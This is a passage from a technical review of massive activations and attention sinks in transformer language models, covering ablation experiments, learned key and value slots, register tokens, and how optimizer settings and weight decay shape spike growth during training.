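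Testing whether sinks need spikes requires training a model in which spikes can't grow large, so that its queries and keys can adapt from the beginning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained such models, and sinks still formed.

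## The constant bias that spike tokens add to attention outputs

A head that gives most of its attention to a spike token also gives that token's value vector the largest share in its output. This value is nearly constant for the same reason as the key. In Llama 2 7B, it is always close to the same combination of two rows of the head's value matrix:

$$v^* \approx 55\,r_a - 32.5\,r_b$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rows for the two spike channels. As before, the formula leaves out RMSNorm's learned gains.

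### Splitting the attention output

Sun, Chen and colleagues split a head's output for token $t$ into a part from the spike tokens, which form a set $C$, and a part from all other tokens:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \in C} A_{t,j}\,v_j \;+ \sum_{j \notin C} A_{t,j}\,v_j$$

For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in Llama 2 7B, $C$ contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum was nearly the same for every token. For four other short texts, the sum was also very similar across tokens and texts within each of layers 3, 15 and 30, looking only at tokens that came after both spike tokens. The similarity was shown in plots but not quantified.

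The result follows because both spike tokens have almost the same value $v^*$, which makes the first sum approximately $a_t v^*$, where $a_t$ is the total share of attention that token $t$ gives to the spike tokens. How a head divides this share between "Summer" and the full stop makes little difference to the sum. The model's weights fix the sum's direction, and only its length depends on the token. Each head in each layer has its own $v^*$.

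### In what sense it is a bias

A linear layer computes $y = Wx + b$, where the bias $b$ is the same for every input $x$. Llama's attention blocks have no such term. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that the spike tokens supply one, which they call an implicit attention bias.

The comparison holds for the direction of the added vector but less well for its length, because every token sets its own share $a_t$. A token that gives the spike tokens 90 percent of its attention receives $0.9\,v^*$, and one that gives them 50 percent receives $0.5\,v^*$. The second token also takes five times as much from the rest of the text. Let $\bar v_t$ be the average value of the other tokens, weighted by the attention they receive. Then

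$$o_t \approx a_t\,v^* + (1-a_t)\,\bar v_t = v^* + (1-a_t)(\bar v_t - v^*)$$

The first term on the right-hand side, $v^*$, is a true bias because it is the same for every token. The remaining term shrinks as $a_t$ grows, so this share also gates how much the head takes from the text.

If $v^*$ were zero, only the gate would remain. A head could then leave a token almost unchanged by giving nearly all of the token's attention to the spike tokens. Researchers call this a no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing. In the formula above, the bias and the no-op are two cases of one mechanism, and the size of $v^*$ determines which applies. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats them as separate explanations.

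### Setting the spikes to zero or to their mean

To test whether the model needs the spikes, Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote them once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. As replacement values, they used either zero or the spikes' averages over 100 texts. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, C4 and PG-19 (a collection of books), and mean accuracy on five tests.

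| Model | Spikes | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| | mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| | zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| | mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40 percent on these tests, so both models lost all their ability on them when the spikes were set to zero. As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size and saw no loss. This control is weak because the median activation, about 0.2, is already nearly zero. It shows that the number of changed values does not explain the damage, but it can't separate the role of the spikes from their size.

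The test with mean values is more informative because it shows that the model does not need the exact size of a spike. This result was likely even before the test, since a spike token's vector hardly depends on the exact size of its spikes after normalization.

In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced everything that later tokens receive from a spike token. They zeroed the spike tokens' values before the down-projection, so the spikes never formed. In each later layer they inserted a stored key and value, averaged over sample texts, and near the end of the network they put back a stored residual-stream vector. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity on WikiText went from 5.47 to 5.48 and accuracy on eight tests stayed at 62.44 percent. Mistral 7B lost the most accuracy, about one percentage point. For the middle layers, a spike token is therefore nearly equivalent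 to a fixed key and value for each head.

The stored vectors also help with quantization, since the model no longer has to store the spikes. With 4-bit weights and activations, plain rounding raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity to 5,860, while rounding with the stored vectors gave 6.31.

### How much the constant vector contributes

Zeroing the spikes changes the token's key as well as its value, so the collapse could come from the loss of $v^*$ or from attention moving to other tokens.

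*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) separates these effects by setting the first token's value vector to zero while leaving its key in place. Doing this in heads that give the first token more than 75 percent of their attention hardly changed the models' performance, so the key matters far more than the constant vector in those heads. Because the first token's value has the largest weight in these same heads, the result favours the no-op explanation.

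Chen, Lee and colleagues found that $v^*$ is close to zero because the normalized vector of a spike token lies almost entirely along input directions that the value matrix shrinks to nearly nothing. They also found that heads match their queries to the spike token's key mainly through the slowly rotating pairs of entries.

The attention share multiplies the value, so even a small value can make a non-negligible contribution. If $v^*$ is a tenth as long as $\bar v_t$ and the spike tokens receive 90 percent of the attention, they contribute a vector 0.09 times the length of $\bar v_t$, compared with 0.1 times from the rest of the text. How close a model comes to a true no-op therefore depends on both the length of $v^*$ and the attention share.

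Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give a bound that connects them. If a head gives a sink a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1\,V$, the sink's value vector can be at most 22 percent as long as the longest value vector. A head that concentrates its attention on the sink and outputs almost nothing must therefore have a small sink value vector.

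They contrast this case with "broadcast," in which the sink has a value of ordinary size and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token. Attention maps look alike in both cases. They found both cases in DINOv2 Giant, an image model. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had values less than a fifth as long as other tokens' values. In deeper layers, some sinks had values of normal length, and the head's outputs for all tokens were close to multiples of one vector.

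In models that process images and text, the constant vector is also negligible in some cases and most of the output in others. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in models with full attention in every layer, sinks among the image tokens received 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the length of the output. Removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Gemma 4 was an exception. Its image sinks have values of ordinary size, and removing their contribution lowered the cosine similarity to between 0.02 and 0.67.

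### A learned key and value in GPT-2

If a model builds spikes in order to obtain a fixed key and value, supplying these directly should make the spikes unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ to every attention head:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

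$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one per row, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The effect is the same as adding a token that every query can attend to but that has no residual-stream vector and never passes through a feed-forward block. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads with 64 entries per key, this would add about 18,000 parameters to the existing 124 million.

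They trained a standard GPT-2, a GPT-2 with a learned token in front of every sequence, and a GPT-2 with the added key and value. All three reached the same validation score, 3.04. They call this number a perplexity, but it is probably the training loss, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 21. Massive activations formed in the first two models and not in the third, where the largest values rose gradually with depth. They also tried three other ways to supply a bias:

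| Change to the attention heads | Massive activations |
|---|---|
| None | yes |
| Learned token in front of every sequence | yes |
| Learned key and learned value | no |
| Extra key and value, both fixed at zero | yes |
| Learned extra entry in every query and key | yes |
| Learned vector added to every output | yes |

In the last row, each head has a true bias $b$, the same for every token, and the model still developed spikes. Spikes therefore provide more than a constant vector. A learned key also lets the amount of attention on the extra slot vary from token to token, as it does with a spike token.

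The version with zeros is harder to interpret because either its fixed score or its zero value could explain why spikes remained. Attention to the extra slot adds nothing to the output, so the slot can serve as a no-op. But its score is zero for every query, so a head can use it only by lowering the scores of all the other tokens. Training a model with a learned key and a value fixed at zero would distinguish between the two explanations.

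The added key and value move the attention sink to the extra slot, although the survey concludes that they eliminate attention sinks along with massive activations. In the modified GPT-2, most attention went to this slot, even in the first layer.

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that, in models with 124 million parameters, giving heads a "phantom" slot for unused attention reduced the first token's share of attention from 6.0 to 0.5 percent. The first token's value vector was 42 percent as long as those of later tokens in the ordinary model and 99 percent as long in the model with the phantom slot. This suggests that heads learn to shrink the first token's value because they use it as a sink.

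Sun, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small GPT-2, which they trained on about 2 billion tokens. They leave open whether the approach would work at larger scale.

### Models that tolerate losing their spikes

Owen and colleagues repeated the zero and mean tests on the 17 models in which they had found massive activations. The table gives perplexity on WikiText with a beginning-of-sequence marker, ordered by how much zeroing increased it.

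| Model | Unchanged | Spikes set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
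| OLMo 7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

Eight models got only slightly worse, three got clearly worse and six collapsed. The 2024 result on Llama 2 is therefore correct but does not hold for all models. Within Gemma 3, the 4B model degraded far more than the smaller and larger ones, so size does not predict the damage.

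The mean test gave much more uniform results. Owen and colleagues calculated separate averages for first tokens and later tokens, because their spikes differ in size. Perplexity hardly changed in any model when the text began with the marker. Without the marker, it rose slightly in Gemma 3 4B (from 8.47 to 9.00) and Gemma 3 12B (from 14.35 to 14.91). Spikes thus behave like constants in nearly all of these models, even those that can do without them.

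Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse, though they noticed a weak tendency for models whose spikes jump early, stay level and drop at the end to degrade most. Part of this pattern may arise because the test zeroes the values only once, where they first appear. In Phi-2, OPT and Falcon 2 11B the spikes grow over several layers, so later blocks can rebuild much of what the test removed. A small drop in performance in these models shows only that they can do without the early part of the spike. Zeroing the spike channels after every layer would be a stricter test.

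Gemma 2 9B's tolerance may be real, since Oh and colleagues also found that Gemma 2 lost almost no performance when they removed its massive weights. Gemma 2 2B fits this less well, because its perplexity rose more than twelvefold.

### The added key and value in a larger model

Owen and colleagues retested the learned key and value with much longer training, using a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 50 billion tokens. They confirmed that the added pair greatly reduced the largest activations, but the model scored lower than the standard one on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, throughout training. Equal validation scores in the first experiment therefore did not guarantee equal ability.

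In the one-billion-parameter Llama-style model, the method did not remove the spikes at all. Attention went to the extra slot in layers 3 through 6, then returned to the beginning-of-sequence token.

They compared it with two other changes. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) replaces every normalization step with a function that squeezes each value separately into a fixed range. Target Variance Rescaling (TVR) rescales the weights during training to keep their spread near a chosen value. The table gives the largest and median activation magnitudes and the mean accuracy on seven tests.

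| Change to the Llama-style model | Largest | Median | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Learned key and value | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| DyT | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Learned key and value, with TVR | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| DyT with TVR | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

TVR alone reduced the largest activation by a factor of six, but left it more than 1,000 times the median. Adding the learned key and value brought the ratio below 1,000 and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The learned key and value alone lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, though accuracy rose on three of the seven tests.

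It is still unclear why the method works in GPT-2 but fails in the Llama-style model. The two differ in their feed-forward blocks, normalization, position encoding, size and training data. If spikes served only to provide a fixed key and value, the Llama-style model should not have needed them once it had both.

Attention stayed concentrated on a few tokens in all of these models, including the two without normalization. Owen and colleagues take this as evidence that normalization matters less for this concentration than Sun, Chen and colleagues had proposed.

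### Massive activations and adversarial robustness

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues propose a function unrelated to attention. They argue that very large values make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, including adversarial changes, which an attacker chooses to alter the output.

Their argument starts from hidden units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Each unit switches at a boundary, the set of vectors $x$ for which $w \cdot x + b = 0$. Between boundaries the network is a linear function, so a small change has a simple effect unless it moves the vector across one. The distance from $x$ to a unit's boundary is $|w \cdot x + b|/\lVert w\rVert$. Suppose channel $k$ is so large that the rest of the vector, $x_{-k}$, has a length below $\eta\,|x_k|$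 for some small $\eta$. Then

$$\text{distance} \ge \frac{|x_k|\,\big(|w_k| - \eta\,\lVert w_{-k}\rVert\big) - |b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The distance grows with $x_k$ if the unit gives channel $k$ enough weight to make the bracket positive. A large enough $x_k$ moves the vector away from the boundaries of all such units at once.

To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the largest activations in three trained models. They measured accuracy, consistency (the percentage of predictions that stay the same under attack) and local complexity (the number of boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of the input).

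| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |

Zeroing the same number of random activations changed little. In stored training checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, robustness also increased as the massive activations grew.

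The results show that large values keep these networks away from boundaries, but they are weaker evidence that this makes the models robust. Zeroing the largest values also greatly reduced the models' accuracy, and a damaged model may change its predictions easily for other reasons. Like the Llama 2 control, the random control is weak because most randomly chosen activations are small. Replacing the large values with their means and then attacking the model would test whether constant values are enough for robustness.

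Fahradyan and colleagues state that their theory leaves out attention and normalization. Leaving out normalization matters for transformers because, when a spike already dominates a vector, making the spike larger moves the vector hardly any further from a boundary after RMSNorm.

The theory also requires large values on every token, since the model makes a prediction from each token's vector. The GPT and Pythia models meet this requirement, but the spikes in Llama 2 can't move the vectors of other tokens away from boundaries. Fahradyan and colleagues leave this case to future work. In a simple network they trained to recognise handwritten digits, the large values appeared in different channels for different digits, so they carry information about the input and are not constant biases.

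### Register tokens in image models

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, can also have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in CLIP and DINOv2, in fixed channels but on patches that varied from image to image. Darcet and colleagues (2023) added extra learned tokens, called registers, to the patches in some versions of DINOv2, and proposed that registers collect information about the whole image.

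In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, spikes appeared only on the third of the four registers, and the classification token attended mostly to that register. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced all register vectors in every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, stayed at 87.0 percent in this model and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in three smaller ones. The registers therefore act as fixed biases for this task, much like the learned key and value in GPT-2.

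Fesser and colleagues found both no-op and broadcast sinks among the registers of DINOv2 Giant. Most had very small values, but a smaller group, the broadcast sinks, had values of ordinary size and added nearly the same vector to every patch. In their tests on pretrained image models, removing the contribution of broadcast sinks noticeably changed the final patch vectors. Replacing a sink's value with another sink's value changed them much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value.

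## How massive activations grow during training

A newly initialized model has no massive activations. They develop during training. Researchers can follow this growth in the Pythia models because their developer, EleutherAI, released 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each model, from step 0 to step 143,000. A step is one update of all the weights.

### Growth curves in the Pythia models

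In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues studied nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At regular intervals in training, they divided the largest activation in each layer by the median and averaged this ratio over ten texts. They did not require the largest value to exceed 100, because the smallest models show the same pattern at lower values. By the end of training, the ratio had reached 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest.

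The curves have two shapes. In the middle layers, the ratio climbs ever more slowly and is still rising when training ends. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it rises quickly, peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then falls. One formula fits both shapes:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x_t}\log x_t + K, \qquad x_t = \gamma t + t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step, $A$ sets the height of the curve, $\gamma$ and $t_0$ set its timing, and $\kappa$ sets how soon it turns downwards. When $\kappa$ is near zero, the curve is a plain logarithm. The average $R^2$ across 188 layers was 0.984, where 1 is a perfect fit.

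Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues have no theory that leads to this formula. The fit is also less surprising than it looks, because the formula has five free parameters and the curves are smooth. A three-parameter alternative scored above 0.96 in six of the nine models, but much lower in the other three.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

$$\kappa\,x\log x = 1, \qquad t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{x - t_0}{\gamma}$$

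For any positive $\kappa$, the ratio given by the formula therefore peaks and then falls back towards $K$. For the middle layers, this is an extrapolation, because their ratios never started to fall during training.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tried to predict the five parameters from a layer's position and the model's depth, width and number of heads. On the 20% of layers held out for testing, the best $R^2$ was 0.85 for $K$ and 0.66 for $\kappa$, but only 0.06 for $\gamma$, which has the most influence on when the peak comes. The architecture thus predicts the final level much better than the timing. The test was also fairly easy, because the held-out layers probably came from models whose other layers were in the training set, and all nine models share one design.

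One prediction is that models with fewer heads for their width end up with higher ratios. The head-size experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues mostly support this, since models with fewer, larger heads tended to have larger spikes.

### Chance decides which channels spike

Three of the same researchers, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, continued this work in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. They trained models with 51, 203 and 380 million parameters from scratch and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. Most of their experiments use the smallest model, which has 8 layers and 512 channels and trained for 40,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. They also analysed checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

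Some models had several runs that differed only in the random seed. The table lists the three largest channels on the sink token, in numerical order.

| Model | Run | Largest channels |
|---|---|---|
| 51M | seed 1337 | 207, 308, 399 |
| 51M | seed 2024 | 114, 263, 399 |
| Pythia 410M | default | 130, 357, 966 |
| Pythia 410M | seed 1 | 27, 110, 345 |
| Pythia 410M | seed 2 | 216, 424, 584 |

The three Pythia runs have no spike channel in common. The number of spike channels, the layer where the spike first appears and the position of the sink token also differ between seeds.

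Within a training run, the channels that carry the massive activations are settled early. In Pythia 410M, the three channels that ranked highest at the end of training had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the top channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, which stayed on top from about step 5,000. The top three channels were also the same on ten unrelated passages of text.

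### From many candidates to three channels

The ratio of the largest channel to the median mostly settles long before the spike channels stand clearly apart from the others. In Pythia 410M, it had mostly settled by step 10,000. McClendon and colleagues measured how far the spike channels stood apart by sorting the sink token's channels by size and finding the largest ratio between two neighbours. In the same model, this second ratio began near 1, so the sizes formed a continuous range, and reached about 17 by the end of training.

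Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 percent. Medium-sized channels shrank one after another, and the channel that had ranked fourth collapsed. The top three gained about 2.9 times as much as the other channels lost, so their growth was more than a transfer from the rest.

The surviving channels partly compensate for one another. At step 16,000, McClendon and colleagues set each of the three surviving channels in Pythia 410M to zero at every layer, one channel at a time. This lowered the average share of attention on the first token by only 0.004 to 0.015. Setting all three to zero together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

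Training also seems to control the token's overall size more than the size of any one channel. McClendon and colleagues doubled the weights that write to the largest channel in the 51-million-parameter model, then trained it for 300 more steps. Training removed 73 percent of the excess in the token's root mean square. When they spread an equal excess over the 16 largest channels, training removed 71 percent, even though this changed the token's direction far less.

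Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) propose a mechanism that would explain why overall size matters. Gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, accumulate at the sink token because many later tokens attend to it. RMSNorm divides these gradients by the token's root mean square, so a large spike keeps them small. McClendon and colleagues found that the product of gradient and root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 whichever large channel they removed. This is a weak test of the proposal because removing the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent. The product would have varied little even if the gradient did not depend on the root mean square.

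None of the measurements explains why some candidates survive and others collapse. Accuracy also fell to chance when Subramanian and colleagues trained only a few large weights, so training those weights alone cannot produce a working model.

### Why Adam may favour single channels

The simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Nearly all language models use Adam or its variant AdamW instead. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients ($m$) and one of its squared gradients ($v$). Leaving out small corrections, the AdamW update is

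$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} + \lambda w\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The term $\lambda w$ is weight decay, and $\lambda$ is its coefficient.

Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes steady gradients count for more than large ones. If a weight's gradient is always 0.001, both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are 0.001, and the weight moves by about the learning rate at each step. If the gradient alternates between 0.001 and −0.001, $m$ is close to zero and the weight hardly moves.

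Adam also treats each coordinate separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). SGD moves along (3, 4), whereas Adam's first step is along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), both methods move along it. Rotating the residual stream barely changes a transformer's computation, so the architecture does little to explain why outliers line up with single channels. According to McClendon and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues (2023) ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors as causes of this alignment and traced it to Adam.

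Their own measurements in Pythia 410M support part of this account. For the weights $w$ that write to a channel, with gradient $g$, they computed

$$G = \frac{-\langle w, g\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

which measures how strongly training pushes the weights to grow, as a fraction of their current size. A channel's weights grow if $G$ exceeds $\lambda$, which is 0.01 in Pythia. With raw gradients, $G$ was about 0.0001, far too small. After Adam's division it exceeded 0.01 for the large channels and stayed near zero for random ones. However, $G$ was no higher for the channels that survived than for those that later collapsed, so Adam's rescaling explains how large channels hold their size but not which ones win.

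### The rotated optimizer

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested Adam's role directly in *From Attention to Activation*. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to the gradients, rescales them as Adam does, and rotates the result back. It keeps Adam's speed but does not favour the model's own axes.

The table compares outliers in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters across optimizers. The measure is kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and rises when a few values are extreme. The two SGD models trained eight times as long as the others.

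| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp (keeps only $v$) | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

All of these models also used "softmax-1", a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator. It lets a head's shares add up to less than one, so the head can attend to nothing. This is equivalent to adding a key and value fixed at zero, which Sun, Chen and colleagues had tried in GPT-2. The comparison therefore does not show whether SGD prevents spikes in a model with ordinary attention.

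A longer experiment separated the two changes. The table gives the kurtosis of the first token and of the later tokens in models with 130 million parameters.

| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2 style, first token | Llama 2 style, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| softmax-1 only | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
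| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers on later tokens but hardly affected the first token, where the massive activations are. In the Llama-style model, OrthoAdam alone had no effect. Combining it with the change that lets heads distribute less than all of their attention nearly eliminated the outliers in both models. Adam's preference for single channels may therefore be necessary for massive activations in these models, but it is not their only cause. The first token still develops extreme values under OrthoAdam if every head has to distribute all of its attention.

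Normalization also mattered. Kaul and colleagues used a version of RMSNorm with one learned scaling factor for the whole vector. When they went back to a separate factor for each channel, as in Llama, kurtosis rose from 3 to 381, even with OrthoAdam and softmax-1. Separate factors allow channels to be scaled differently, and the rotation inside the optimizer does not remove this difference.

Later papers disagree about how much the Adam account explains. *S2D* (2026), a paper on quantization, describes the extreme sizes as preventable artifacts of AdamW but treats the directions of the large values as meaningful. McClendon and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues (2025), who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers by replacing Adam with an optimizer that favours no axes. Kaul and colleagues had seen a similar result in a GPT-2 model of the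 same size, where OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together lowered the first token's kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, concludes that massive activations have a function. He gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a protected part of the residual stream, reserved for the output from which the model makes its prediction. An outlier on the first token still formed in a fixed channel of the protected part, although this design should have removed massive activations if they were a side effect of using one residual stream for everything. A penalty that pushed the protected part towards fewer active values made the outlier larger. These results do not contradict the Adam account, because the experiment changes the residual stream and not the optimizer, and Adam could still cause a useful value to end up in a single channel.

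### Weight decay limits the growth

If Adam's rescaled updates enlarge the weights that write the spike, weight decay should counteract that growth. McClendon and colleagues tested this by restarting the 51-million-parameter model near its peak and training it for another 8,000 steps, with and without weight decay. They kept the learning rate constant so that its usual decline could not affect the result. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but fell by 11 percent with it over the period they compared. It fell by 18 percent when they combined weight decay with the planned decline in learning rate.

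This test concerns the median, not the largest activation, which was noisier and levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of falling.

They then trained with decay coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With higher coefficients, the spike peaked earlier and at a lower value. The peak size was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. With no decay, the spike did not peak within the run.

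They explain the exponent with a balance between growth and decay. Let $m$ be the size of the spike, and assume that it is proportional to the length of the weights that write it. Growth stops when Adam's version of $G$ has fallen to $\lambda$. If the push on the weights changes as a power $m^q$, then $G$ is proportional to $m^{q-1}$, and

$$m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/(1-q)}$$

The measured exponent of about −0.5 corresponds to $q = -1$, a push proportional to $1/m$ that weakens as the spike grows. Because $q$ comes from the same four runs, they do not test the model. A separate measurement of the weights' length is a better test. With this push, the length should grow with the square root of time, and it did so before the peak.

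Ordinary weights could follow the same two laws, however. Suppose each update has a fixed length $s$ and points at right angles to the existing weights. It then adds $\eta^2 s^2$ to their squared length, while decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. The two balance at

$$\lVert w\rVert = s\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

which again gives an exponent of −0.5, and without decay the length again grows with the square root of time. McClendon and colleagues acknowledge that a balance of this kind is a general property of training with weight decay. Their results therefore show that decay limits the spike, but not that spikes obey a special rule.

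The model also does not cover the decline after the peak. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the length of the weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the spike shrank, so weight decay was not shrinking these weights. The spike per unit of weight length fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and the experiments do not show why. Multiplying the two gives a spike of about 45 before the decline and 37 after it. Both are well below the 2024 threshold of 100, so the detailed results on decay come from a model whose spikes are small by the usual definition.

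In one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the ratio of the largest activation to the median rose steadily to about 400, even though the largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then fell. The ratio kept rising after the peak because the median fell faster. The logarithmic climbs in Pythia's middle layers may thus reflect shrinking ordinary values as well as growing spikes.

### Optimizer settings in a seven-billion-parameter model

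Sun, Canziani and colleagues, at New York University, varied the optimizer settings at a much larger scale. Their baseline is a Llama-style model with 32 layers and seven billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. It uses AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1 and a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, which sets how long past gradients affect the average $v$. The learning rate rises to 0.0003 over 2,000 steps and then falls to a tenth of that. The paper lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, which comes to 10 billion tokens rather than 100 billion, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

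Each row of the table changes one setting of the baseline.

| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
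| Learning rate never declines | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| $\beta_2$ = 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| $\beta_2$ = 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Without weight decay, the largest activation was 3.2 times as large as in the baseline, but the sink ratio fell. Normalization limits the effect of very large spikes, which explains why the sink ratio did not rise, but not why it fell. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that the ratio reflects how well training went, and the slightly worse perplexity without decay is consistent with that. The run in which the learning rate never declined is a counterexample, because it had a higher sink ratio than the baseline but worse perplexity.

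These results agree with the experiments in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, although its subtitle calls the growth "weight-decay-driven", which would imply that removing decay makes spikes smaller. In the small model, spikes kept growing throughout the run without decay, and more decay made them smaller. The subtitle is misleading, and the body of the paper supports a narrower claim, that Adam's updates drive the growth and weight decay determines when it stops and how large the spike gets.

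The training-length result also fits a rise followed by a decline. Doubling the training data cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848, while the sink ratio rose. But these values come from the ends of two separate runs, and the longer run's learning rate presumably declined more slowly, so they do not show a single spike shrinking over time. Spikes need not keep shrinking with more data. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on far more text, and its largest activation is 2,622.

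The results agree only in direction with the rule that the peak is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. The rule gives an infinite value at $\lambda = 0$, so it cannot predict the 12,275, which depends on how long the model trained. Testing the rule at this scale would take several runs with different nonzero decay coefficients, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried only 0 and 0.1.

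## Whether attention sinks need massive activations

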